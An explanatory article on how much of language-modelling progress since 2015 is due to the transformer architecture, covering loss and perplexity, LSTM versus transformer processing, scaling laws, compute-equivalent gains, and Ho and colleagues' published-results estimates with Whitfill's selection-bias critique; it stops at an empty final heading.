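# How much of language-modelling progress since 2015 is due to the transformer architecture

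## What is being attributed, and how it is measured

A language model is a program that estimates which piece of text comes next. In 2012 the best ones struggled to form a coherent sentence, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Little more than a decade later, hundreds of millions of people were using models such as GPT-4. In between, developers adopted a new neural network design, the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). They also gathered more and better text, refined their training methods and used far more computing power.

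Researchers who try to separate these causes disagree about how much the transformer contributed. It accounts for 20 to 23% of the gains from better algorithms in an estimate based on published results, and for about 72% in a controlled experiment. Both percentages compare logarithms of the amount of computation used, which matters because more computation improves a model's predictions.

### Loss and perplexity

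Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. Given the start of a text, a model estimates for every token in the vocabulary the probability that it comes next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully ...", where "blue", "green" or "clear" is a likely next word and "refrigerator" is not. During training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network) to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in a large body of real text.

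The score for a single prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Full confidence in the right answer costs nothing, and the penalty climbs steeply as p approaches zero. Here are invented figures for four words of the completed sentence:

| Correct token | Probability p | Penalty, −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| Pond | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| is | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| so | 0.10 | 2.30 |
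| blue | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The penalties add up to 4.61, and their average, 1.15, is the loss (in full, the cross-entropy per token). Half of it comes from one bad guess, on "so". Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here e^1.15 or about 3.2, so the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among roughly three equally likely tokens. A second model that gave probability 0.5 to each of the four words would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Older papers mostly report perplexity and newer ones mostly report loss, but each can be converted exactly into the other.

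Losses are comparable only between models that predict the same text, split into the same tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) warns that some constants in its formulas depend on the vocabulary and tokenization and so have no fundamental meaning.

No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Even a perfect predictor could not be sure whether a writer will call the pond blue or clear. The lowest achievable loss, or floor, depends on the text. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, set it at 1.9 for the web text they use and hold it constant across models. The loss above the floor is called the reducible loss, and it follows simple laws. With a floor of 1.9, a drop in loss from 2.9 to 2.4 reduces the total loss by 17% but halves the reducible loss.

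### How an LSTM and a transformer process a sentence

Before the transformer, the leading design was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. It is a recurrent network: it goes through the text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. For the Walden Pond sentence it begins by turning "The" into a list of numbers, an embedding. It combines this embedding with two further lists left over from the previous step, the cell state c and the hidden state h. Three gates, each a list of numbers between 0 and 1, control the combination. The forget gate f sets how much of each entry of the old cell state to keep, the input gate i sets how much new content g to add, and the output gate o sets how much of the result to pass on:

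cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · gₜ

hₜ = oₜ · tanh(cₜ)

(The multiplication is entry by entry, and tanh maps numbers to values between −1 and 1.) A final layer turns hₜ into probabilities for the next token. The network then repeats these steps for "water". By the time it reaches "beautifully", any remaining information about "water" has passed through six updates of the cell state.

A transformer takes in all eight words together. Because it doesn't process them in order, it first adds a code for each word's position to that word's embedding. The embeddings then pass through a series of layers, each with two stages. In the attention stage, every position produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update "beautifully", the layer multiplies the query at that position with the keys of all eight positions, divides the results by the square root of the keys' length, and converts these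 scores into weights that sum to 1. The output is the weighted sum of the values. Vaswani and colleagues write this as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V are tables of the stacked queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. "Water" is therefore one step away from "beautifully", as is every other earlier word. Each layer runs several of these attention operations, called heads, in parallel. In the second stage, a small feed-forward network transforms each position separately and passes the result to the next layer.

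A mask sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. The list of numbers at "Pond" thus depends on "The water of Walden Pond" and on nothing after it, and the model can use it to predict "is" without having the answer among its inputs. (The original transformer was a translation system with two halves, an encoder and a decoder. The language models in this literature mostly keep the decoder alone.)

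The mask lets a transformer train on every position at once. The whole sentence is available during training, so each position is a separate prediction with a known answer. A transformer layer needs only the previous layer's output at each position, so the hardware can compute all the positions together. An LSTM can train on the same predictions, but it cannot compute the hidden state h₈ before h₇. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) contrasts embeddings, which can all be computed simultaneously, with hidden states, which must be computed one by one. On a passage of 1,000 tokens, an LSTM layer takes 1,000 consecutive steps, while an attention layer takes a small fixed number, whatever the length. Graphics processors do thousands of multiplications at once, so an LSTM layer leaves much of their capacity idle, while an attention layer fills it.

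Attention requires much more computation on long passages, because the number of comparisons between positions grows with the square of the passage's length. The transformer's speed advantage also applies largely to training. When it generates text, it too must finish one token before starting the next.

The claim that only the transformer can be trained in parallel along the sequence is true when the comparison is with the standard LSTM and the methods that people used to train it. *ParaRNN* (2025) describes modified LSTM cells that can also be trained this way. It uses Newton's method, which solves equations by successive correction, to find all the hidden states together in about three rounds. A doctoral dissertation, *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026), disputes more broadly that recurrent networks are "inherently sequential", as Vaswani and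 colleagues had described them. These techniques arrived well after developers had chosen the transformer.

### Training compute and the scaling law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that go into training a model. Kaplan and colleagues give the usual estimate. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations for a model with N parameters. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, costs about twice as much again. That makes 6N operations per token, and over D tokens of training text

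C ≈ 6ND.

Training Chinchilla, a 2022 language model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. This estimate omits the attention computation that grows with passage length, a part that is small in wide networks.

Training compute is measured in operations, regardless of how long they take. If an LSTM and a transformer each use 10²⁰ operations, their training compute is equal, even if the LSTM takes far longer on the same machine. The unit used by both main studies therefore does not directly reflect the transformer's best-known practical advantage, which is faster training on the same hardware.

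More compute lowers the loss in a regular way. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 transformers of different sizes on different amounts of text and summarised their losses in one formula, the scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite training data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as the model and the data grow.

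The original constants were inaccurate because the fitting procedure stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the data from a published graph and obtained E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these values, a model with 70 million parameters trained on 1.4 billion tokens has penalties of 0.90 and 0.94 and a loss of 3.66. Chinchilla has a thousand times as many parameters and tokens, which reduces both penalties to about 0.08 and the loss to 1.97. A million times the compute therefore cuts the reducible loss by a factor of about 12.

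If a developer divides the budget well between parameters and tokens, the reducible loss falls in proportion to C raised to the power −αβ/(α+β). With the constants above, this scaling exponent is about 0.18, and halving the reducible loss takes some 49 times as much compute. If the exponent were 0.10, the same halving would take 1,024 times as much. Any conversion of losses into compute is therefore very sensitive to the exponent. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to transformers, and an LSTM may need different constants or exponents.

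### Compute-equivalent gain

Loss is an awkward measure for comparing innovations. With the same constants, an improvement of 0.1 is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 1.4 for the small model in the example and by about 300 for the one of Chinchilla's size. Researchers therefore express an innovation's benefit in compute from the start.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, describe how to measure the gain from a new method in terms of compute. They were considering techniques applied after a model's main training, but the procedure works for any change of method. Researchers train one model with the old method, making the best use of an amount of compute C, and another with the new method and the same C. They measure the new model's performance, then estimate C′, the compute the old method would have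 needed to match it. The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain, so the gain is 5× if the old method would have needed five times the compute.

The gain is always relative to an older method, the reference algorithm, and it can vary with the compute budget. Suppose a new method achieves with 10¹⁸ FLOP what the old one achieves with 10¹⁹, and with 10²⁰ FLOP what the old one achieves with 10²¹. The gain is 10× at both budgets, and the two methods trace parallel curves on a graph of performance against the logarithm of compute. If the old method instead needs 10²² FLOP to match the second result, the gain is 10× at the small budget and 100× at the large one, and the curves spread apart. Gundlach and colleagues therefore define the gain as a function of compute, f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. A single multiplier is the value of f at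 one budget.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain. If a developer uses 10²² FLOP to train a model with a method that has a gain of 10×, the effective compute is 10²³ FLOP, which is how much the old method would have needed for the same result.

"Algorithm" is defined very broadly here. Gundlach and colleagues count everything except the compute itself as part of the training algorithm, including the architecture, the procedure for adjusting the parameters, and the division of the budget between parameters and data. Measured algorithmic progress can also include gains from better training text. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, acknowledge that their method cannot separate improvements in the data from improvements in how well a model uses it, and Epoch AI has since called "algorithmic progress" probably a bit of a misnomer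 for that reason. Both studies leave out work on a model after its main training, such as teaching it to follow instructions.

### From multipliers to percentages

Suppose two innovations work independently, one giving a 10× gain and the other a 100× gain, so that together they give 1,000×. How much of the combined gain is due to the second?

If each innovation's share is measured by subtraction, the result depends on which came first. If the 100× innovation comes before the 10× one, it raises effective compute from 1 to 100, which is 99 of the total increase of 999 units, or about 10%. If it comes second, it raises effective compute from 10 to 1,000, which is 990 units, or about 99%. Logarithms remove the problem because they turn multiplication into addition. The base-10 logarithms of 10, 100 and 1,000 are 1, 2 and 3, so the 10× innovation gets one third of the credit and the 100× innovation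 two thirds, in either order. Any other base gives the same fractions. Logarithms also suit the scaling law, under which multiplying compute by a given factor always cuts the reducible loss by the same proportion.

Converting gains to log shares hides some of the uncertainty about their size. Suppose one innovation gives a 10× gain and a second gives about 100×, but the second could be as low as 30× or as high as 300×. That tenfold range would matter a great deal to anyone planning a computing budget, but it moves the second innovation's log share only from 60% to 71%. The share also depends on the total gain. If someone discovers an overlooked third gain of 1,000×, the share of the 100× innovation drops from two thirds to one third, even though its own gain is unchanged.

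The calculation also assumes that gains multiply, which may not always be true. Gundlach and colleagues point to Adam, a procedure for adjusting parameters that makes transformers more efficient, whereas most of the best LSTMs used other procedures. If the two hypothetical innovations, worth 10× and 100× separately, overlapped and gave 500× together instead of 1,000×, their log shares would be 37% and 74%. These add up to 111%, so someone would have to decide which share to reduce. A log share also applies to only one compute budget. If the second gain is 10× for small models and 100× for large ones, its share is half for the small models and two thirds for the large ones.

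### Two questions

The total in these examples includes only gains from better algorithms, but developers also made progress over the same years by using more compute. Suppose the two innovations bring their 1,000× gain while training compute also grows 1,000×. Effective compute then grows a millionfold, and the 100× innovation accounts for two thirds of the gains from better algorithms but one third of all progress. Both fractions are correct, but people often quote one when they mean the other. The 20 to 23% and the 72% are both shares of the gains from better algorithms, so neither is the transformer's share of all progress.

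The share of all progress is the harder of the two to estimate, because the transformer may have contributed to the growth in training compute. Ho and colleagues note that if the architecture makes it easier to use compute productively, some of the gains from scale are indirectly due to it, and their figure could understate its importance. The obvious mechanism is parallel training. Measuring this effect would require knowing how much compute developers would have used to train LSTMs if nothing better had come along.

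No study isolates exactly the period since 2015. Ho and colleagues use models from 2012 to 2023 and extrapolate their total gain from 2014, the publication year of the earliest model in their data with known training compute. Their choice of starting year directly affects the total, which grows with every year it spans. Gundlach and colleagues compare their own total with estimates for 2012 to 2023.

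## Estimates from published results

The estimate of 20 to 23% comes from Ho and colleagues, who used results that other researchers had published between 2012 and 2023 instead of training their own models. They fitted a scaling law to these results, with publication date as a proxy for the quality of the algorithms, and then measured how far transformers depart from the general trend.

### A method from image recognition

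Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) had developed the method for image classifiers in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. Earlier researchers had picked a target, such as the accuracy of the 2012 classifier AlexNet, and recorded how little compute later models needed to reach it. They found that the compute needed halved every 16 months. But the halving time depends heavily on the target. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and 0.67 months for 88%. The 88% figure is shorter because an early model might need almost unlimited compute to reach a recent standard.

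They therefore fitted a single formula to all the models at once. In the formula, accuracy depends on compute and data, and a given amount of either counts for more in each later year. The fit gave a halving time of about nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

The formula assumes a constant rate of improvement. Estimating a separate value for each year would have been less biased, but Erdil and Besiroglu had too few models to do that, and they warn readers not to conclude that the pace really was constant. Ho and colleagues kept the assumption when they adopted the method. This is a problem for estimating the transformer's contribution, because a constant rate spreads any sudden improvement evenly over the whole period.

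### The models in the data

Ho and colleagues gathered about 410 language models from 226 papers, each with a perplexity on at least one of three standard collections of text. WikiText-103 and WikiText-2 consist of Wikipedia articles and share the same test text. Penn Treebank is older and contains mostly newspaper text. The fit also requires each model's publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data, and about 231 models had all the required data. Ho and colleagues excluded models that look up text in an external store, compressed models and a few other types that they expected to scale differently. In the main analysis, they used at most three models per paper.

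About 85% of the models were trained on the training portion of the dataset used to test them, and roughly another 13% were trained on both the training and test portions. Refitting the formula to the 85% alone made little difference. Among models with known training compute, about 80% used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. Data from before 2017 are sparse.

### Calendar year in the scaling law

The starting point is the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. Ho and colleagues replace its number of parameters N and number of training tokens D with effective quantities that grow with the publication date Y:

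N_eff = N · e^(g(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D · e^(h(Y − Y₀))

L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

Y₀ is a reference year, and g and h are the yearly rates at which better algorithms increase the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of data. In the version of the paper published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, the fitted value of h is about 1.27 and that of g is almost zero. Since e^1.27 is about 3.6, a model from 2020 would learn as much from a given text as a model from 2019 would from 3.6 times as much text.

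Training compute is about 6ND, so effective compute grows at a rate of g + h, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(g + h) years. The rounded coefficients give a halving time of 0.55 years, or 6.6 months. Ho and colleagues measured the uncertainty by bootstrapping: they randomly resampled their set of models 100 times and refitted the formula each time. The median halving time was 6.1 months, and 90% of the results lay between 3.3 and 11.3 months.

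The split between g and h is much less certain than their combined effect. Redraws with a higher coefficient for g had a lower one for h, so the data cannot show whether algorithms made better use of parameters or of text. The sum of the two coefficients was positive in about 95% of the redraws.

Ho and colleagues also set the floor E to zero, because they could not get a plausible estimate of it from their data. Including a floor changed the halving time only slightly, to 5.4 months. With the floor at zero, their "reducible loss" is the whole loss, whereas Gundlach and colleagues subtract a floor of 1.9.

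The formula has no term for a model's internal design. It predicts the same loss for any two models with the same size, training data and publication date, even if one is an LSTM and the other a transformer, or one comes from the best laboratory of the day and the other from the worst. The first author, Anson Ho, conceded in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) that the assumption of equal quality across laboratories is "clearly false".

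### Choosing among 90 specifications

Ho and colleagues compared 15 versions of the formula, each at six strengths of a penalty that keeps the coefficients small, for 90 specifications in total. In some versions, progress acts only on parameters or only on data. In others, certain coefficients can vary between the three text collections, or the exponents α and β can change over time.

The specifications were compared by leave-one-out cross-validation, which means fitting each formula to all the language models except one, predicting the missing model's loss, and repeating this for every model. A formula with needless coefficients tends to do badly on this test because it fits quirks of the data that don't carry over to the missing model.

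Ho and colleagues chose version 7, in which A and B differ between the three text collections and everything else is shared. It explained about 91% of the variation in the losses. Version 10, which also has a separate rate of progress for each collection, predicted slightly better, with a mean squared error of about 0.042, compared with 0.048 for version 7. They preferred version 7 because it has fewer coefficients and gives one overall rate.

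Version 13 is more relevant to the transformer because it gives transformers their own scaling exponents, so their advantage can grow or shrink with model size. In the NeurIPS text, it has a lower error than version 7 at every penalty strength (0.044 to 0.045, against 0.047 to 0.048). Ho and colleagues still write there that version 7 outperformed it, which was true in their March 2024 preprint, before they corrected errors in the data. The gap is small, so at most these results show that published perplexities can hardly distinguish a constant transformer advantage from one that grows with compute.

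Two simpler versions of the formula, both without the calendar year, indicate roughly how far architecture and date overlap. The first had an error of about 0.063. The second gave transformers their own exponents, which reduced the error to about 0.057. Architecture alone can therefore explain part of the improvement otherwise attributed to the yearly trend, though version 7 still predicts better than either.

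### From eight months to 22,000×

Because the versions gave different rates of progress, Ho and colleagues pooled their estimates. The pooled median halving time for the compute needed to reach a given performance is 7.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months. They summarise this as roughly eight months. At the median rate, the nine years from 2014 to 2023 contain 14.4 halvings, so better algorithms would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000 (2^14.4). Version 7's halving time of 6.1 months would have given a factor of about 210,000.

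The estimated pace of progress also depends on how training data is defined. Ho and colleagues count each text once, even if a model goes through it many times. When they counted every pass, the median halving time fell to 3.0 months, with a 95% interval of 0.9 to 22 months. They doubt that definition because some models go through the same text hundreds of times and learn less and less from each pass.

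Ho and colleagues call the 22,000× figure a naive extrapolation. Their data contain no gain of even 10,000×, which is unsurprising, since early researchers are unlikely to have trained language models with very large amounts of compute. Taken literally, the figure implies that a 2023 model trained with about 4.5 × 10¹³ FLOP could match a 2014 model trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP. They say they have no compelling evidence that such tiny models would work. Some recent innovations may bring little benefit at small scale, where an LSTM can even be more efficient than a transformer.

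More direct comparisons suggest a slower pace. Ho and colleagues looked for later models that matched the perplexity of Megatron-LM, a large transformer from 2019, and found that the compute requirement halved every 11.7 months. For ALiBi, a more recent transformer, it halved every 16.6 months. Each trend rests on a handful of models, depends on the choice of reference model, and begins after the transformer was introduced. Later work on newer models suggests a faster pace. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about 6× per year, whereas a halving time of 7.5 months is equivalent to about 3× per year. The estimate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares models by their capabilities instead of their loss.

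Ho and colleagues estimate that physical training compute grew roughly a millionfold over the same period. Multiplying this by the 22,000-fold gain from better algorithms gives a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute accounts for 58% of that growth and better algorithms for 42%.

### The transformer term

A constant yearly trend cannot show what a single invention contributed, so Ho and colleagues first let the rate of progress differ before and after a chosen year. When they set the break at the start of 2017, progress was markedly faster afterwards. Breaks in 2016, 2018, 2019 and 2020 usually made only a marginal difference. They found no strong evidence of a drastic acceleration, but their test had little power to detect a smaller one.

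They then added one coefficient, γ, which applies only to transformers:

L = σ(γ) · (A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β) for transformers

L = A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β for all other models

The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. If σ(γ) is 0.95, a transformer has a 5% lower loss than a non-transformer with the same number of parameters, amount of training data and publication date. The fit used 103 transformers and 127 other models, most of them LSTMs and other recurrent networks. In the NeurIPS version, the transformer lowers the loss by 5.4%.

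This is a restrictive way to describe an architecture, because the percentage is the same for small and large models. Since σ(γ) cannot exceed 1, the fit could not have shown that transformers do worse than other models. The comparison is with other models of the same date, including improved recurrent networks and newer alternatives as well as the LSTMs of 2015. Because no model in the early years is a transformer, some of the transformer's effect could be counted in the yearly trend.

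Ho and colleagues converted the percentage into compute by using the formula to predict the loss of a transformer and a non-transformer with the same inputs, then finding the change in parameters and data that would make up the difference. This gives a compute-equivalent gain of 9.6×. A small drop in loss corresponds to a large gain because the fitted curve is very flat, and in this range ten times as much compute lowers the loss by only about 5%.

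The 9.6× gain applies to a budget of 10²⁵ FLOP, the scale of the largest models at the time. At 10²² FLOP, the gain is 8.4×. About nine in ten of the models with known compute had used less than 10²² FLOP. The gain is larger at the higher budget because the loss curve flattens as models grow, even though the percentage reduction in loss stays fixed.

For the share, Ho and colleagues divide log 9.6 by log 20,000, a rounded form of the 22,000, and get 23%. That is equivalent to about two years of average progress. The preprint has slightly different numbers throughout:

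| | Preprint, March 2024 | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Halving time, version 7 | 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 months (90% interval 3.3 to 11.3) |
| Halving time, pooled | 7.8 months (95% interval 1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 months (90% interval 1.7 to 22.5) |
| Transformer's reduction in loss | 4.6% (95% interval 3.0 to 7.0) | 5.4% (90% interval 3.8 to 6.9) |
| Gain at 10²⁵ FLOP | 7.2× (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7) | 9.6× (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5) |
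| Gain at 10²² FLOP | 6.6× (95% interval 3.2 to 28.2) | 8.4× (90% interval 4.2 to 19.5) |
| Share of gains from algorithms | 20% | 23% |

Between the two versions, Ho and colleagues corrected errors in the data and pooled a wider range of specifications. The later version reports 90% intervals for the transformer and the earlier one reports 95% intervals, so the narrower intervals in the later version are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. The summary in the NeurIPS text still gives the preprint's range for the gain, 3× to 46×. Other researchers also still use the older results. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, bases its rate of training progress on the older figure of 8.4 months.

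The transformer's share is also uncertain. If the total stays at 20,000×, the 90% interval of 4.3× to 34.5× gives a share between 15% and 36%, and the preprint's 95% interval gives 12% to 39%. Even the top of these ranges is far below 72%, but the ranges don't include uncertainty in the total or in the form of the equation. When Ho and colleagues added the transformer coefficient to other versions of the equation, most gave similar gains and three gave notably larger ones. They also cite an earlier comparison in machine translation that found a gain of 61×.

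A 9.6× gain is only about 9.5% of the 22-billion-fold growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. This share doesn't include the transformer's role in making larger training runs worthwhile.

### Dividing the gains between pairs of models

Ho and colleagues also took pairs of well-known models and estimated how much of the predicted improvement in perplexity from one to the other came from larger models, more data and better algorithms. Readers can easily mistake this for another estimate of the transformer's importance.

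When an improvement is divided by subtraction, each factor's share depends on the order in which the factors are counted. Suppose an old model has a perplexity of 60. More compute alone would lower it to 40, better algorithms alone to 45, and both together to 30. If compute is counted first, it accounts for 20 points and algorithms for 10. If algorithms are counted first, each accounts for 15. The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is a factor's average contribution over all possible orders. Here it gives compute 17.5 points, or 58% of the improvement, and algorithms 12.5 points, or 42%. With four factors, there are 24 orders to average.

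Ho and colleagues report these results in the NeurIPS version:

| Pair of models | More parameters | More data | Better use of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 16.9% | 40.4% | 43.8% |
| RNN (2012) to Transformer (2018) | 48.1% | 20.6% | 32.1% |
| RNN (2012) to GPT-2 (2019) | 47.7% | 20.1% | 32.9% |
| RNN (2012) to GPT-3 (2021) | 50.2% | 26.0% | 24.4% |
| RNN (2012) to Gopher (2021) | 54.8% | 24.0% | 21.7% |
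| LSTM (2016) to Transformer (2018) | 82.6% | 0.0% | 17.9% |
| LSTM (2016) to GPT-2 (2019) | 72.1% | 16.1% | 12.1% |
| LSTM (2016) to GPT-3 (2021) | 69.9% | 20.0% | 10.3% |
| LSTM (2016) to Gopher (2021) | 68.8% | 17.6% | 13.9% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 56.8% | 38.2% | 5.0% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 (2021) | 63.1% | 29.7% | 7.4% |
| Transformer (2018) to Gopher (2021) | 61.9% | 25.4% | 12.9% |

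RNN is an early recurrent network, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and Gopher are large transformers. The last column shows the contribution of algorithms. Ho and colleagues omit a column for better use of parameters because that contribution is almost always zero.

The calculation attributes 82.6% of the improvement between the 2016 LSTM and the 2018 transformer to the larger number of parameters and 17.9% to algorithms (79.3% and 20.8% in the preprint). These figures don't measure the effect of the new architecture, because the main formula used to calculate them has no transformer term. It contains only the number of parameters, the amount of data and the date, so the 17.9% is the effect of two years of average progress. The figures would be identical if the 2018 model had been an LSTM of the same size with the same training data.

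The 82.6% does not show that a bigger LSTM could have achieved the same improvement. The formula has the same exponents for every architecture, which amounts to assuming that an LSTM would have benefited just as much from the extra parameters. How much they benefit from extra parameters is one of the main ways the two architectures may differ. The percentages also have different denominators, since 17.9% is a share of the whole fall in perplexity between two models, while 23% is a share of nine years of algorithmic gains, measured in logarithms of compute.

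Ho and colleagues conclude from these pairs that compute scaling, meaning more parameters and more data, accounted for 60 to 95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5 to 40%. This range matches the preprint's table, but in the revised table the algorithmic share reaches 43.8%, for the step from the RNN to the LSTM. Erdil and Besiroglu had earlier found a larger role for algorithms in image recognition, mostly between 25% and 70%.

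Algorithms account for a smaller share of progress in the later pairs. One possible reason is that the transformer was a pivotal invention and the advances after it were less important. Ho and colleagues think it more likely that spending on compute grew faster, because they found no slowdown in algorithmic progress when they tested for a break in 2018. The table is not evidence for either explanation, because the formula behind it assumes a constant rate of algorithmic progress.

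### Acknowledged limits

The transformer's estimated effect is smaller than that of some differences in how researchers trained and tested their models. For a model with a loss of 3, roughly the level of Megatron-LM, a 5.4% reduction in loss lowers perplexity by about 15%. Ho and colleagues cite a case in which changing the tokens from whole words to word fragments lowered an LSTM's perplexity by about 30%. They expect this change to appear in their data as a one-time improvement from around the time of GPT, OpenAI's first transformer language model, and to exaggerate progress at that point. In another case, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data lowered a model's perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59.

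Ho and colleagues argue that such inconsistencies are unlikely to explain the overall trend, a 10% reduction in perplexity every year for a decade. They add that most models tested on a given dataset use similar vocabularies, and that adjusting for vocabulary size left the halving time almost unchanged, at 5.5 months. These are reasonable arguments for the overall trend but weaker ones for the transformer term, because a single change in practice that coincided with the new architecture could have an effect as large as the one attributed to the transformer.

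These estimates do not control for context length, the amount of preceding text that a model can use. Transformers may be better than recurrent networks at using long contexts, so tests with more than 1,000 tokens of context could show a larger advantage for transformers. By a rough calculation, the yearly drop in loss from longer contexts was 10 to 60% as large as the drop from algorithmic progress.

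Better algorithms and larger training budgets also arrived together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that developers' choices about compute may bias the result. The 20% and 23% figures are estimates of a specific innovation's impact, and Epoch AI says in its own summary of the study that the statistical model "cannot reliably estimate the impact of specific innovations". Ho and colleagues recommend experiments for that purpose.

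Ho and colleagues tried excluding transformers to measure how fast the other architectures improved, but this removed about half of the models and left too few to show whether the others had improved at all. The preprint estimated a halving time of 8.8 months without transformers, almost as fast as the 8.4 months for all models. Its 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, where a negative halving time means that algorithms were getting worse. With the corrected data, the 90% interval was −11.7 to 8.0 months.

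## Why the published-results estimates are uncertain

Ho and colleagues measured a drop in loss of about 5% and converted it into a compute gain of 7× to 10×. The conversion depends on how steeply loss falls as compute grows, which is very uncertain from published results. An error in that slope would greatly change the transformer's estimated gain, but would change its estimated share of algorithmic progress much less.

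### From a 5% drop in loss to a 7× gain

Suppose that loss falls as a power of training compute, in proportion to C^(−c), and that a transformer's loss is lower by a fraction r than that of another model with the same compute. The other model needs k times as much compute to catch up, where k^(−c) = 1 − r. The gain is therefore

k = (1 − r)^(−1/c)

This approximation comes close to Ho and colleagues' numerical result. In their preprint, r is 0.046, and the fitted exponents are 0.068 for parameters and 0.040 for data. If a developer divides the budget optimally between the two, c is about 0.025 and the formula gives 6.6×, compared with the published 7.2×.

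If c were 0.05, the gain would be only 2.6×. The preprint gives a slope of this size, describing loss as falling roughly as C^(−1/20). This slope is close to the average of the two exponents, 0.054. But compute grows with the product of parameters and data, so a developer with ten times the compute cannot have ten times as much of both. The lower value, 0.025, fits the equation better.

Ho and colleagues also tried a formula with total compute in place of parameters and data. It gave a much flatter curve, with a slope of 0.004, which would turn the same 4.6% into a gain of about 130,000×. They rejected this formula as unrealistic. It predicts the same loss for a model with one parameter and 10²⁴ training tokens as for one with a trillion of each.

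Earlier experiments on transformers produced steeper curves than the fit to published results. Hoffmann and colleagues found exponents of around 0.3 for parameters and data, several times those in the published-results fit. Ho and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because most of the models in their data fall within a range of compute where the competing curves have similar slopes.

The loss floor probably matters too. Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents describe the reducible loss, which is the loss above the floor. Ho and colleagues set the floor to zero and fitted the whole loss, which flattens as it nears the floor. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, the reducible loss has a slope of 0.18 at every scale, while the whole loss has a slope of about 0.09 for a model with 70 million parameters and 0.014 for Chinchilla. A slope of 0.025 is therefore not implausible for a curve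 fitted without a floor.

Ho and colleagues put little weight on this explanation because adding a floor to their formula barely changed the exponents. However, the fitted floor was zero for WikiText-103, 0.21 for Penn Treebank and −0.11 for WikiText-2, and a negative floor is impossible. The floor evidently can't be estimated from their data, so the check is weak evidence of how a realistic floor would change the slope.

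### Whitfill's selection argument

Whitfill argues that the slope could be wrong for another reason, which is that developers choose how much data and compute to use. The formula used by Ho and colleagues gives all algorithms of the same date the same quality. Whitfill adds a term ε for how much better or worse a developer's algorithms are than the date alone would predict. Ignoring the floor and the error due to finite model size, and taking logarithms, gives

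ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year (Y − Y₀) − βε

D is again the amount of training data and Y the publication date. The yearly rate of algorithmic progress is β_year/β, the yearly improvement in log loss divided by the exponent for data. Nobody can observe ε, so a regression on published results has to leave it out. This biases the estimate if ε is related to the amount of data, and Whitfill gives reasons to expect either a positive or a negative relationship.

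Developers with the most data may also have the best algorithms, since a team that is good at collecting and processing text is likely to be good at training models. If so, the regression attributes some of the algorithms' effect to the data, so it overestimates β and underestimates progress.

The opposite could happen if better algorithms reduce the need for data. In Whitfill's example, Anthropic and xAI compete to release the best model, and Anthropic's better algorithms let it win with a modest dataset. If Anthropic cares only about being ahead, it has no reason to collect more data. Larger datasets then tend to go with worse algorithms, so the regression underestimates how useful data are and overestimates algorithmic progress.

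Whitfill proves that the bias in β_year/β has the opposite sign to the covariance between ln D and ε, assuming that datasets grow over time, more data helps, algorithms improve and any negative covariance is not too large. Whitfill doesn't know the sign of the covariance, so the estimate of β_year/β could be too high or too low.

To see how large the bias might be, Whitfill ran simulations using the actual dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' data and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% a year when the correlation between data and algorithm quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The results depend on how much algorithm quality is assumed to vary, and Whitfill warns against taking the exact figures seriously.

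### The factor of nine

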